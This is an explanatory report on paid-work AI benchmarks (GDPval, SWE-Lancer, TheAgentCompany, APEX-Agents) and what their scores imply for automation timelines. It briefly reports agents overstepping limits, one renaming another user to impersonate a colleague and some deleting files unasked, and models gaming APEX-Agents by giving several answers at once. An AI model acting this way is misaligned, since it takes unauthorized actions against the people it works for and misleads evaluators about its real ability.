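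By April 2026 the headline rate was becoming less useful for ranking the best models. GPT-5.5 was 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4. If OpenAI still used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, the margin of error on a score of 85% would be between 2 and 5 points, depending on how similar the nine grades for a task tend to be. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored 82.3%, lower than the standard model, although it did better on the other tests OpenAI reported for both. This looks like a *ceiling effect*, where a test distinguishes less well between AIs because their scores are near the highest it can measure.

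OpenAI credited the December scores to expert human judges but didn't identify the graders of the latest deliverables in its April announcement. The 220 tasks have been public since September 2025, so developers can practise on them, unlike the private projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI reported in September that extra training had raised an experimental GPT-5's score.

### GDPval-AA

In July 2026 OpenAI reported scores on GDPval-AA instead of an official win-or-tie rate (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). GDPval-AA is a version of the suite run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers.

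GDPval-AA runs models on the 220 public tasks in Artificial Analysis' own scaffold, which includes a command line and a web browser. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the scores are Elo ratings calculated from blind pairwise comparisons of deliverables. Unlike the Remote Labor Index's Elo scale, this one includes no human professionals. The current version fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600 and rates the other models relative to it.

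A difference in rating can be converted into an expected share of wins. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by roughly 150 Elo points when Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) came out in February. A lead of that size implies that Opus 4.6 would win about 70% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, but it does not show whether either model would beat a person.

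The ratings can't be compared across versions of the test either. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1769. A month later, on version 2, the same models had 1600 and 1494. The ratings fell because Artificial Analysis had reset the scale, not because the models had become worse, and the gap between the two models stayed about the same.

Estimating the experts' rating on GDPval-AA from the official win-or-tie rates gives inconsistent results. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with experts, a lead of about 300 points if ties count as wins. Its rating on version 2 was 1494, so the experts would be at about 1190. Gemini 3.1 Pro's official rate was 67.3%, a lead of about 125 points, and its preview version was rated 962, which would put the experts at about 840. Different scaffolds, graders and rules for ties could all contribute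 to this 350-point gap. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't use GDPval-AA to work out when AI reached parity with experts.

GDPval-AA is still useful for comparing models now that their official scores have bunched together. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the ratings don't reliably rank these three. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months before Opus 5.5, was rated 1730. By the formula above, Opus 5.5 would win about 69% of comparisons against it.

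The two suites now rank the top models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 5.5 but scored 1830 on GDPval-AA, slightly below Opus 5.5. The models seem to have converged in their ability to produce office documents like those in GDPval, but not to complete freelance projects, many of which are visual.

### Why experts preferred the human's work

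Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written explanations for four of the AI systems in the first round into categories. The table combines those categories into three and gives each as a percentage of all the system's deliverables.

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
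| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failing to follow instructions was the most common problem for all four models. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, ignored data in the reference files, or used the wrong format. Claude's documents and slides looked best, while GPT-5 was stronger on plain text. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts, together with a few scaffold changes, reduced many of its formatting faults and raised its win rate by 5 points. GPT-5 did worse with shorter briefs that left out some context.

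Graders rarely cited factual errors in their explanations, which is a little surprising because the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. These errors are harder to spot than a missing file, so they may be more common than the table suggests.

The percentages in the table are also small compared with how often the models lost. Claude lost about 52% of its comparisons, but the listed problems appear in at most 15% of its deliverables. For GPT-5 the corresponding figures are 61% and 18%. In many of the other losses, the expert's work was probably just better.

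In a follow-up, the researchers took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts in the occupation to rate how bad its work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", a category for deliverables that would do harm in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was usable but weaker than the human's. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, only about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use by this standard. Its win-or-tie rate of 39% therefore understated how much of its work was usable, because graders compared it with an experienced professional's work and not with the minimum that a client or manager would accept.

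### Try the model, then fix it yourself

OpenAI announced that the best models completed GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It acknowledged that those figures cover only the time and price of running the model. Someone still has to check the work and redo whatever isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the savings when an expert does this.

Let H be the time an expert needs for the task, M the time the model takes, R the time an expert needs to review the result, and w the probability that the result is good enough. If the expert tries the model once and does the task alone when the result falls short, the expected time is

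M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the public tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average (H), and graders took 109 minutes when they first judged a task (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes (M), and its w was 39%. The expected time with the model is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without it. The researchers also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R) / w on average.

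| Model | w | Speed of the model alone | Speed when trying once | Speed when trying until it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have lost time. Trying once saves time only if w exceeds (M + R) / H, which is about 27% when the model is fast. The savings in money are slightly larger, because reviewing costs $86 on average and doing the task costs $361. With GPT-5, the work is 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

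Checking time limits how much better models can raise these speed-ups. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied against experts 70.9% of the time and worked more than 11 times as fast as they did, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. If expert and reviewer times stayed the same, trying GPT-5.2 Thinking once per task would make an expert about 1.5 times as fast. Even an instant model that was always right would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because checking each result would still take 109 minutes. Larger gains would require faster checking, or enough trust to skip it.

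The estimates err in both directions. They include review of the AI's work but not of an expert's, though a manager would often review that too. They also assume that the expert starts over after the AI fails, when fixing its version might be quicker, and they count usable but weaker work as a failure.

Other assumptions make the estimated savings too large. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises whether the work is good enough. The graders who supplied the review times could compare the work with an expert's deliverable, which someone at work would not have. The estimate for repeated tries also uses the average w for every task. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, an expert who kept trying would waste every extra attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of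 GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, or roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables. In medicine or law, one such mistake could cost more than the time saved on the other 54.

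## SWE-Lancer, TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents

Human graders make the Remote Labor Index and GDPval slow and expensive to run. SWE-Lancer, TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents use software for most of the grading, so testers can run them on each new model at much lower cost, but the suites can include only work that a program or a language model can check. Models scored low on all three at release. The best models have since passed more than 80% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks and more than 80% of the tasks in the current version of APEX-Agents.

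### Writing code and choosing code

In a SWE-Lancer coding task, the AI gets an application's code from before a problem was fixed, along with a description of the problem, the steps that reproduce it, and the behavior the client wants. It has to change the code to fix the problem. According to The Decoder, the jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. One $1,000 job dealt with profile pictures that looked different across pages.

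An *end-to-end test* checks the result by operating the whole application as a user would, whereas a unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation. For the profile pictures, the test logs in, uploads pictures and switches between accounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, professional software engineers wrote these tests by hand, and reviewers checked each set three times. The AI can't see the tests while it works.

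In a manager task, the AI reads several freelancers' proposals for solving the same problem and picks one, without writing any code. One task is about inserting images on an iPhone, and the proposals differ in how they handle clipboard formats and how often the app would ask the user for permission. The AI's answer is right if it matches the choice people made at the time.

The answer key for a manager task is therefore a past decision, and such decisions depend on circumstances. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng et al., 2026) studied 339 discussions of paid software problems, collected with SWE-Lancer's method. In 43% of the discussions, the main reason for choosing a proposal was that it seemed safer, for example because it changed less code. In 29%, the main reason was that it fixed the cause of the problem and not only the symptom. In 14 discussions, the people in charge chose the proposal that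 promised the fastest delivery.

An AI may make a defensible choice and get no credit, so the highest realistic score on manager tasks is probably well below 100%. The lowest realistic score is above zero, because a model that picks at random will sometimes be right.

### Tasks solved and dollars earned

OpenAI reports both the share of SWE-Lancer tasks a model solves and the amount freelancers were paid for those tasks, which it counts as the model's earnings.

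The two measures can differ widely because task prices vary so much. Suppose a suite had twenty bug fixes at $50, nine jobs at $1,000 and one feature at $32,000, for a total of $42,000. An AI that failed only the feature would solve 29 of 30 tasks, or 97%, but earn $10,000, or 24% of the money. If it solved only the feature, its success rate would be 3%, but it would earn 76% of the money.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model, SWE-Manager-8B, to choose between proposals, and compared it with GPT-5 on SWE-Lancer's manager tasks. The task counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

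| Model | Tasks right, out of 265 | Share of tasks | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 117 | 44.2% | $99,875 | 37.8% |
| SWE-Manager-8B | 141 | 53.2% | $152,750 | 57.8% |

The small model, SWE-Manager-8B, leads GPT-5 by 9 points when scored by tasks and by 20 points when scored by dollars. The tasks GPT-5 got right paid $854 on average, while those SWE-Manager-8B got right paid $1,083.

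Dollars earned is a misleading measure for manager tasks because an AI that picks the right proposal gets credit for the full payout, which went to the freelancer who did the job. According to figures from Tan and colleagues, manager tasks account for about $264,500 of the $500,800 in Diamond, SWE-Lancer's public set. At launch, the best model could have earned $208,050 on Diamond, but much of that was probably credit for choosing other people's solutions rather than for programming.

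A dollar score also depends on where the prices come from. The follow-up suite in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* has over 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. The paper reports an average of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million. But 1,100 tasks at $306 come to only about $340,000, so a dollar score on that suite would be hard to interpret.

### SWE-Lancer scores since February 2025

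| Published | AI system | Coding tasks solved | Manager tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 44.9% |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 20% | 44% |
| Early 2025 | Deep research | About 46% | About 51% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at launch. Deep research, OpenAI's agent for long research assignments, soon scored much higher. The three 2026 scores come from an appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and are the latest OpenAI has reported.

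SWE-Lancer's coding tasks were no longer a hard test by December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which solves three quarters of them. OpenAI seems to agree. The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* doesn't list the suite among its tests of AI self-improvement, and the announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex names four other benchmarks as the ones OpenAI uses to measure coding, agentic and real-world abilities.

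The rise from 26% to 81% in a year is too large to be an artefact, but several things besides better models may have added to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes an update to the dataset on July 17, 2025, so scores from before and after that date come from different versions. The Diamond tasks have been public since the launch. A scaffold's procedure also affects scores. Tan and colleagues had agents write several proposals and combine the best ideas into one plan before coding, which raised the share of coding tasks solved by 7 points over a simple agent, to 55.6%.

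Manager scores have changed much less. GPT-5 scored 44% in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 a year earlier, although the test setups may have differed. One reason could be that the answer key can depend on circumstances such as a client being in a hurry, which better programming skill doesn't help a model guess. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers only the coding tasks, so a forecaster who follows OpenAI's reports sees only the half of the suite where progress was fast.

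### Inside the simulated company

Unlike SWE-Lancer's jobs, which need little contact with other people, many tasks in TheAgentCompany begin with the AI finding out which colleague to ask. The AI is a new employee at a fictional software company. It has a computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line, and it can use four internal websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the 17 colleagues, each with a name and a job, such as David Wong, the finance director.

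Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours building the 175 tasks in *TheAgentCompany*. They drew on O\*NET (the US government database that OpenAI used for GDPval), their own experience and suggestions from language models. They favored tasks with clear goals because a program has to check the result. Nobody had paid for these tasks, and the builders warn against using the benchmark results to judge whether a whole job is at risk.

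In one finance task, the AI must fill in part of an American tax form for research credits, using a spreadsheet of the firm's finances, a list of wages and the official instructions. Two of the questions are ambiguous, and the AI is supposed to ask Wong about them. Correct answers to all 16 questions are worth 5 points, and contacting Wong is worth 3.

Each of these steps is a *checkpoint*, a milestone worth a number of points. For most checkpoints, a short program inspects the files, the websites or the record of what the AI did. In 51 tasks, a language model helps judge answers that a program can't match by keyword.

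### How partial credit works

A task counts as complete only if the AI passes every checkpoint. TheAgentCompany also has a score that gives credit for unfinished work:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × C

C is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't, so half of the score depends on progress and half on completion.

In one of the project management tasks, the AI has to close a *sprint*, a short period of planned work on a piece of software. An agent that the researchers use as an example got this far:

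| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished items to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code and run a script that measures how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The agent copied the code but couldn't run the script. It earned 4 of 8 points and didn't complete the task, so it scored 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 25%. With 7 points it would have scored 44%, and with all 8 it would have scored 100%. The last point is worth more than the other seven together, which fits work where an unfinished report is of little use.

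The formula also gives a measure of how far agents got on the tasks they failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The extra 9 percentage points came from the 69.7% of tasks it didn't complete, where it got half credit for its share of the points. That share must have averaged about 26% (0.09 / 0.697 / 0.5).

### Results by type of work

The table shows how many tasks of each type three models completed.

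| Type of work | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 (38%) | 21 (30%) | 9 (13%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 (34%) | 8 (28%) | 0 |
| Project management | 28 | 11 (39%) | 12 (43%) | 5 (18%) |
| Administration | 15 | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) | 0 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 0 |
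| All | 175 | 53 (30%) | 46 (26%) | 15 (9%) |

Gemini completed 37% of the tasks in software engineering, human resources and project management, but only 12% of those in administration, data science and finance. Many people would find the administrative tasks easier than the programming. Xu and colleagues, who built the suite, suggest the gap exists because AI developers train their models heavily on code, which has many public examples and well-known benchmarks, while businesses keep their spreadsheets and expense forms private.

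The website an agent had to use may explain its results as much as the type of work does. Gemini completed 9 of the 70 tasks (13%) that involved ownCloud, the firm's document website, and 44 of the other 105 (42%). When ownCloud opens, a welcome window covers the page. The main scaffold, OpenHands, reads web pages as text, and agents using it often couldn't find the button that closes the window. Some of the poor results in office work may therefore reflect the scaffold rather than the model's grasp of finance. A second scaffold, OWL RolePlay, works from images of the page and had less trouble with the window, but it got lost in complicated pages and completed none of the ownCloud tasks. With GPT-4o as the main model, OWL RolePlay completed 4.0% of all tasks, compared with 8.6% for OpenHands.

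TheAgentCompany also lists social skills among the agents' weaknesses. In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom on the team to meet next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. Poor social skills seem to have been mainly a problem for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each completed 29% of the tasks that involved the chat system, close to their overall rates. GPT-4o completed 5% of them, against 9% overall.

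In another failure, more worrying for an employer, an agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat system changed another user's name to that person's and carried on as if it had found them.

The best score in *TheAgentCompany* is still Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3%. Google released that model in spring 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 24.0% with an older version of OpenHands, so part of the small gain may come from the scaffold. The paper also has no human score for comparison. People checked that every task was possible, but the researchers lacked the resources to measure how well or how fast professionals would do them. For forecasters, the results show what agents could do in early 2025 but are too few to establish a trend. The environment has remained useful, and *TheMCPCompany*, a later suite, builds on it because it offers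 agents far more possible actions than other benchmarks do.

### Files left behind by a project

Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts and training data, had 256 experts build the 33 worlds of APEX-Agents. For each world, a team spent 5 to 10 days on an invented project, such as planning a wellness company's expansion into new countries. Members took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. A world holds 166 files on average, and the AI has to find the few that matter for its task.

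The clutter in APEX-Agents is deliberate. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, describe the context of office work as "messy, incomplete, and spread across documents and chat threads". Brand and Burnham found duplicate files and half-finished work on unrelated projects. By contrast, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI only the files it needs.

The tasks are often short. In one *APEX-Agents* example, the AI must report a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its profit per share. The AI has to take the price from one financial model in the files and the profit from a particular set of annual accounts, and reply with a number to two decimal places. The output is a message in 422 of the 480 tasks and a new or edited file in the other 58. To check the time estimates, experts who hadn't seen the tasks did 96 of them, and took 1.4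 hours on average.

Each task has one to ten requirements, four on average, and the experts included only those that a correct answer must meet. The main score, *Pass@1*, is the probability that an agent meets all of a task's requirements in a single attempt. Mercor estimates it by running each agent eight times on every task.

The agents were unreliable across these repeated runs. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate at launch, 24.0%. It passed 13% of the tasks in all eight attempts and 37% in at least one, so on almost a quarter of the tasks it passed some attempts and failed others. Its average rubric score was 39.5%, well above its pass rate.

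Agents did worse on tasks that asked for a file than on tasks that asked for a message, with the three best scoring 5 to 7 points lower. When the same agent passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another, the successful attempt took about six fewer steps on average, probably because the agent hadn't got stuck repeating actions that didn't help. In 36 of 30,720 runs, agents deleted files without being asked to.

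### Many answers for the price of one

The AI judge at launch was Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that led the ranking. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the 747 requirements used to test it. It showed no sign of favoring its own answers, though the sample for that check was small.

Despite this accuracy, an agent could game the suite by giving several answers to one question. Suppose the correct price-earnings ratio is 21.37, and an agent replies that it is 21.37 by one method, 22.05 by another and 20.80 by a third. The judge passes this reply because it states the required ratio, though a banker who sent a client three ratios would have to explain which one was right.

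Mercor noticed in July 2026 that models were raising their scores this way. It removed some scores from its leaderboard and withheld others. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call the behavior *scattergunning* and describe a revised suite that gives such answers no credit. They concede that an agent that can't ask questions may reasonably cover both readings of an ambiguous task. They therefore had experts audit the tasks three times so that each has a single correct answer, and added the missing information to the files.

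The information is still hard to find. It may be in an old email about how the firm prefers to calculate an average, and an agent that doesn't look for it will probably fail the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the worlds' messages in 93% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in about 15%, even though they were told in the instructions that the files and messages might contain useful context. Kimi K3 was much more likely to pass when it searched.

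### From 30% to 75%, on two different tests

| Date | Version | Best AI system | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February 2026 | 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| September 8, 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Late September 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| October 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |

The February score comes from Brand and Burnham, the Sonnet 5.5 score from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and the Gemini 4 Argon score from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. The best score rose from 30% to about 75% in seven months, but the suite changed during that time. The next table lists the main changes and whether each probably raised or lowered the scores.

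| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Probable effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 | Unclear |
| Task wording and files | Some tasks open to more than one reading | One correct answer, with the information in the files | Higher |
| Software available to the agent | Some packages missing | Nearly all the packages that agents try to use | Higher |
| Several answers at once | Often passed | Score zero | Lower |
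| Maximum number of steps | 250 | 100 | Slightly lower |

The step limit for the new version comes from Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). The limit should rarely affect the best models, most of which averaged far fewer than 100 steps in the original tests.

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Bennett and colleagues report that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, but the effect varied between models. The new judge lowered some older models' Pass@1 scores by more than 20% but did not lower those of most recent models, so no single correction could convert old scores into new ones. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on version 1.1, or Sonnet 5.5 on version 1.0, under otherwise identical conditions would measure the effect of the version change.

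Most of the rise is probably still real. The best score on version 1.1 rose 14 points between early September and late October, with no change to the test. Mercor's margins of error are about 4 to 5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. A forecaster should treat the two versions as separate series. Scores from other laboratories need similar care, because the tests in *Is Bash All You Need?* used each model's default reasoning effort, whereas Mercor's leaderboard uses the maximum.

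The new judge's errors would also probably keep even a perfect agent from scoring 100%. On a sample that Mercor had labeled by hand, the judge wrongly rejected 8.0% of the requirements that an answer had met. If that rate held across the suite and the errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass only 72% of tasks with four requirements (0.92⁴). Gemini 4 Argon's score of 82.4% suggests that the real loss is smaller, perhaps because the sample contained unusually difficult cases.

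Training on similar tasks can also raise scores. Mercor reports in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled the APEX-Agents score of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). A different open model, trained on about 2,000 cases, ranked first in corporate law and fourth overall. Mercor sells this kind of training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

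How much this matters for a forecast depends on what the models learned. Getting better at legal research in general would also make a model more useful to a law firm, but learning what the rubrics tend to ask for would not. Mercor published all 480 original tasks in January, with their rubrics and model answers, so other developers have been able to train on them too.

Tasks that no developer has seen would help to tell the two apart. Mercor has tried this by writing extra questions for other public benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original questions and 63.2% on the extended version. Some of that drop may be because the new questions are harder.

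## Three views of what the scores say about timelines

People who follow the scores on paid-work suites draw three conclusions from them. Some take the low scores on work that was sold as a sign that automation is further off than academic benchmarks suggest. Others think the scores started low, as they often do on hard new tests, and are now rising fast enough to support early dates. A third group thinks the suites don't measure the events that forecasters want to date. Few of these people give a date, and those who do rely mostly on other evidence.

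### Low scores on sold work point to later automation

This argument looked strongest in October 2025, when the Remote Labor Index came out. Models were nearing the maximum score on the hardest knowledge benchmarks and already did fairly well on agent benchmarks, which mostly covered software, research and writing. Freelancers sell a much wider mix of work, so Mazeika and colleagues thought that those tests gave "limited insight into the trajectory of human labor automation".

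Mazeika and colleagues tested AI on projects that clients had paid for, which took professionals more than twice as long as the tasks in comparable benchmarks. The best agents finished almost none of them, far fewer than expected if progress on the older tests had carried over to paid work. They concluded that AI systems were "far from capable of autonomously performing the diverse demands of remote labor".

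Scale AI added that a client pays for a finished job, so an agent that does most of the steps well may still earn nothing. It saw a gap between AI's skill on isolated tasks and the reliability a whole project requires, and it expected the immediate effect to be "augmentation", with AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

In Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work*, Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, said he trusted work that clients had paid for more than synthetic tasks. He said people usually write synthetic tasks to challenge models on specific abilities, while real projects also involve ambiguous briefs, complicated tools and long stretches of work. The article contrasted the results with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs within a few years.

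Some of the press went further than the researchers. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote that the results suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". But Mazeika told Tech Brew that things "could look very different in five years". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that he expected people working with AI to outperform either alone, but that AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as in chess. The Elo ratings also showed newer models improving steadily, even though nearly all their deliverables still failed. Inferring a late date from the 2.5% result requires an assumption of slow progress that the index's builders had not made.

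Anson Ho did give dates after discussing a paid-work suite, but he started from a high score. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he observed in February that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted, and he concluded that GDPval was falling short as an early indicator of automation. He argued that testers need to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with clear endings, and success on those doesn't carry over well to messy work.

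Ho tried AI on three tasks from his own job instead. He judged the results by whether he would use them, and estimated when AI would succeed on its first try.

| Task | Best result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
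| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | A draft he would rather rewrite from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho did not expect to lose his job when AI could do all three. As AI takes over one task, a worker moves on to whatever it still can't do. If Claude became better than his colleagues at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions. Forecasters who equate a job with one activity and predict when AI will manage it will therefore tend to pick dates that are too early. Ho expected AI to do large chunks of his work sometime between 2027 and 2029, and to take "a handful more years" to replace him.

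Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using records of how AI companies use their own models. Many early forecasts rely on time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Naam estimated these horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on general benchmarks, then compared them with the length of real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time inside the companies. The benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the strongest model available on September 1, 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

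Naam's data include little or nothing from Anthropic, and he responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. His comparison supports the idea that real work lags behind tidy tests, but it includes no paid-work suite, so it doesn't show whether a suite such as the Remote Labor Index captures that lag.

### The scores started low and are climbing fast

By July 2026, the Remote Labor Index had also become evidence for early dates. The Center for AI Safety reported that the best automation rate had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, and claimed that this trend directly tracks the automation of remote work. It argued that the index covers a wide range of valuable remote work, that the score is rising rapidly, and that the test conditions are close to real use, since the researchers ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the coding agents that software developers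 use every day, with only small changes. The center agreed that AI still fell short on most projects.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed the scores would keep rising and asked, "What happens to online employment when this reaches 80%?" He accepted that people would invent new kinds of work. But for employment to hold up, they would have to find work that AI can't do, and find it faster than AI learns to do it. AI is also getting better at using the same software as its human competitors. Clark bet that AI would learn faster, and that organizations with few or no people would take over parts of the economy.

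The same newsletter describes how quickly scores rose on OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate ordinary computer programs. In July 2025 the best models scored about 30%, and by June 2026 recent models were scoring about 75%. In the newer OSWorld 2.0, the median task takes a person 1.6 hours instead of 2 minutes. The best model completed 20.6% of the new tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Clark expects these scores to climb as they did on the original version.

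If he is right, the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index was a normal starting score for a difficult new test. The best score on the index rose almost as fast as the best score on OSWorld, an academic benchmark: about 39 percentage points in its first 13 months, compared with about 45 points in 11 months. Two tests can't establish a general rule, and the tasks in OSWorld are not paid work.

Some of the earliest forecasts did not depend on the suites. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

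Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extend several trends, including AI's skill at choosing research directions, the speed-up that AI company staff report, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple extrapolations give dates from 2027 to mid-2028 for AI replacing AI researchers.

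None of the methods they list uses a paid-work suite. That makes sense for their milestone, since an AI doesn't have to design rings or edit advertisements to do AI research. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is compatible with their dates, but they did not derive the dates from it, and a much slower rise might not have changed the dates much.

### The suites measure something other than the milestone

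In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents and argued that even perfect scores on all three would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Besides giving the AI one-shot tasks, the suites leave out the company policies, processes and strategy that a worker has to keep in mind. Even APEX-Agents, which has messy folders, leaves these out. Removing proprietary and personal information may also make the data simpler than it would be at work. Brand and Burnham make an exception for freelancing, where the tidy folders of the Remote Labor Index seem more realistic because freelancers usually know little about a client's business.

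They also found that some GDPval tasks had become easier over time. More than half depend on live web research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

Brand and Burnham think the effect of coding agents on programming is the best guide to what high scores would mean. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, which would transform many jobs without eliminating them. For high scores to show more than that, a suite would need longer pieces of work, set in the messy context of an actual job.

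Epoch AI has since built a test along these lines from its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. A single research group is a small sample of the economy, but the test includes gathering context, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out.

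Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is. Benchmark builders often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And AI developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

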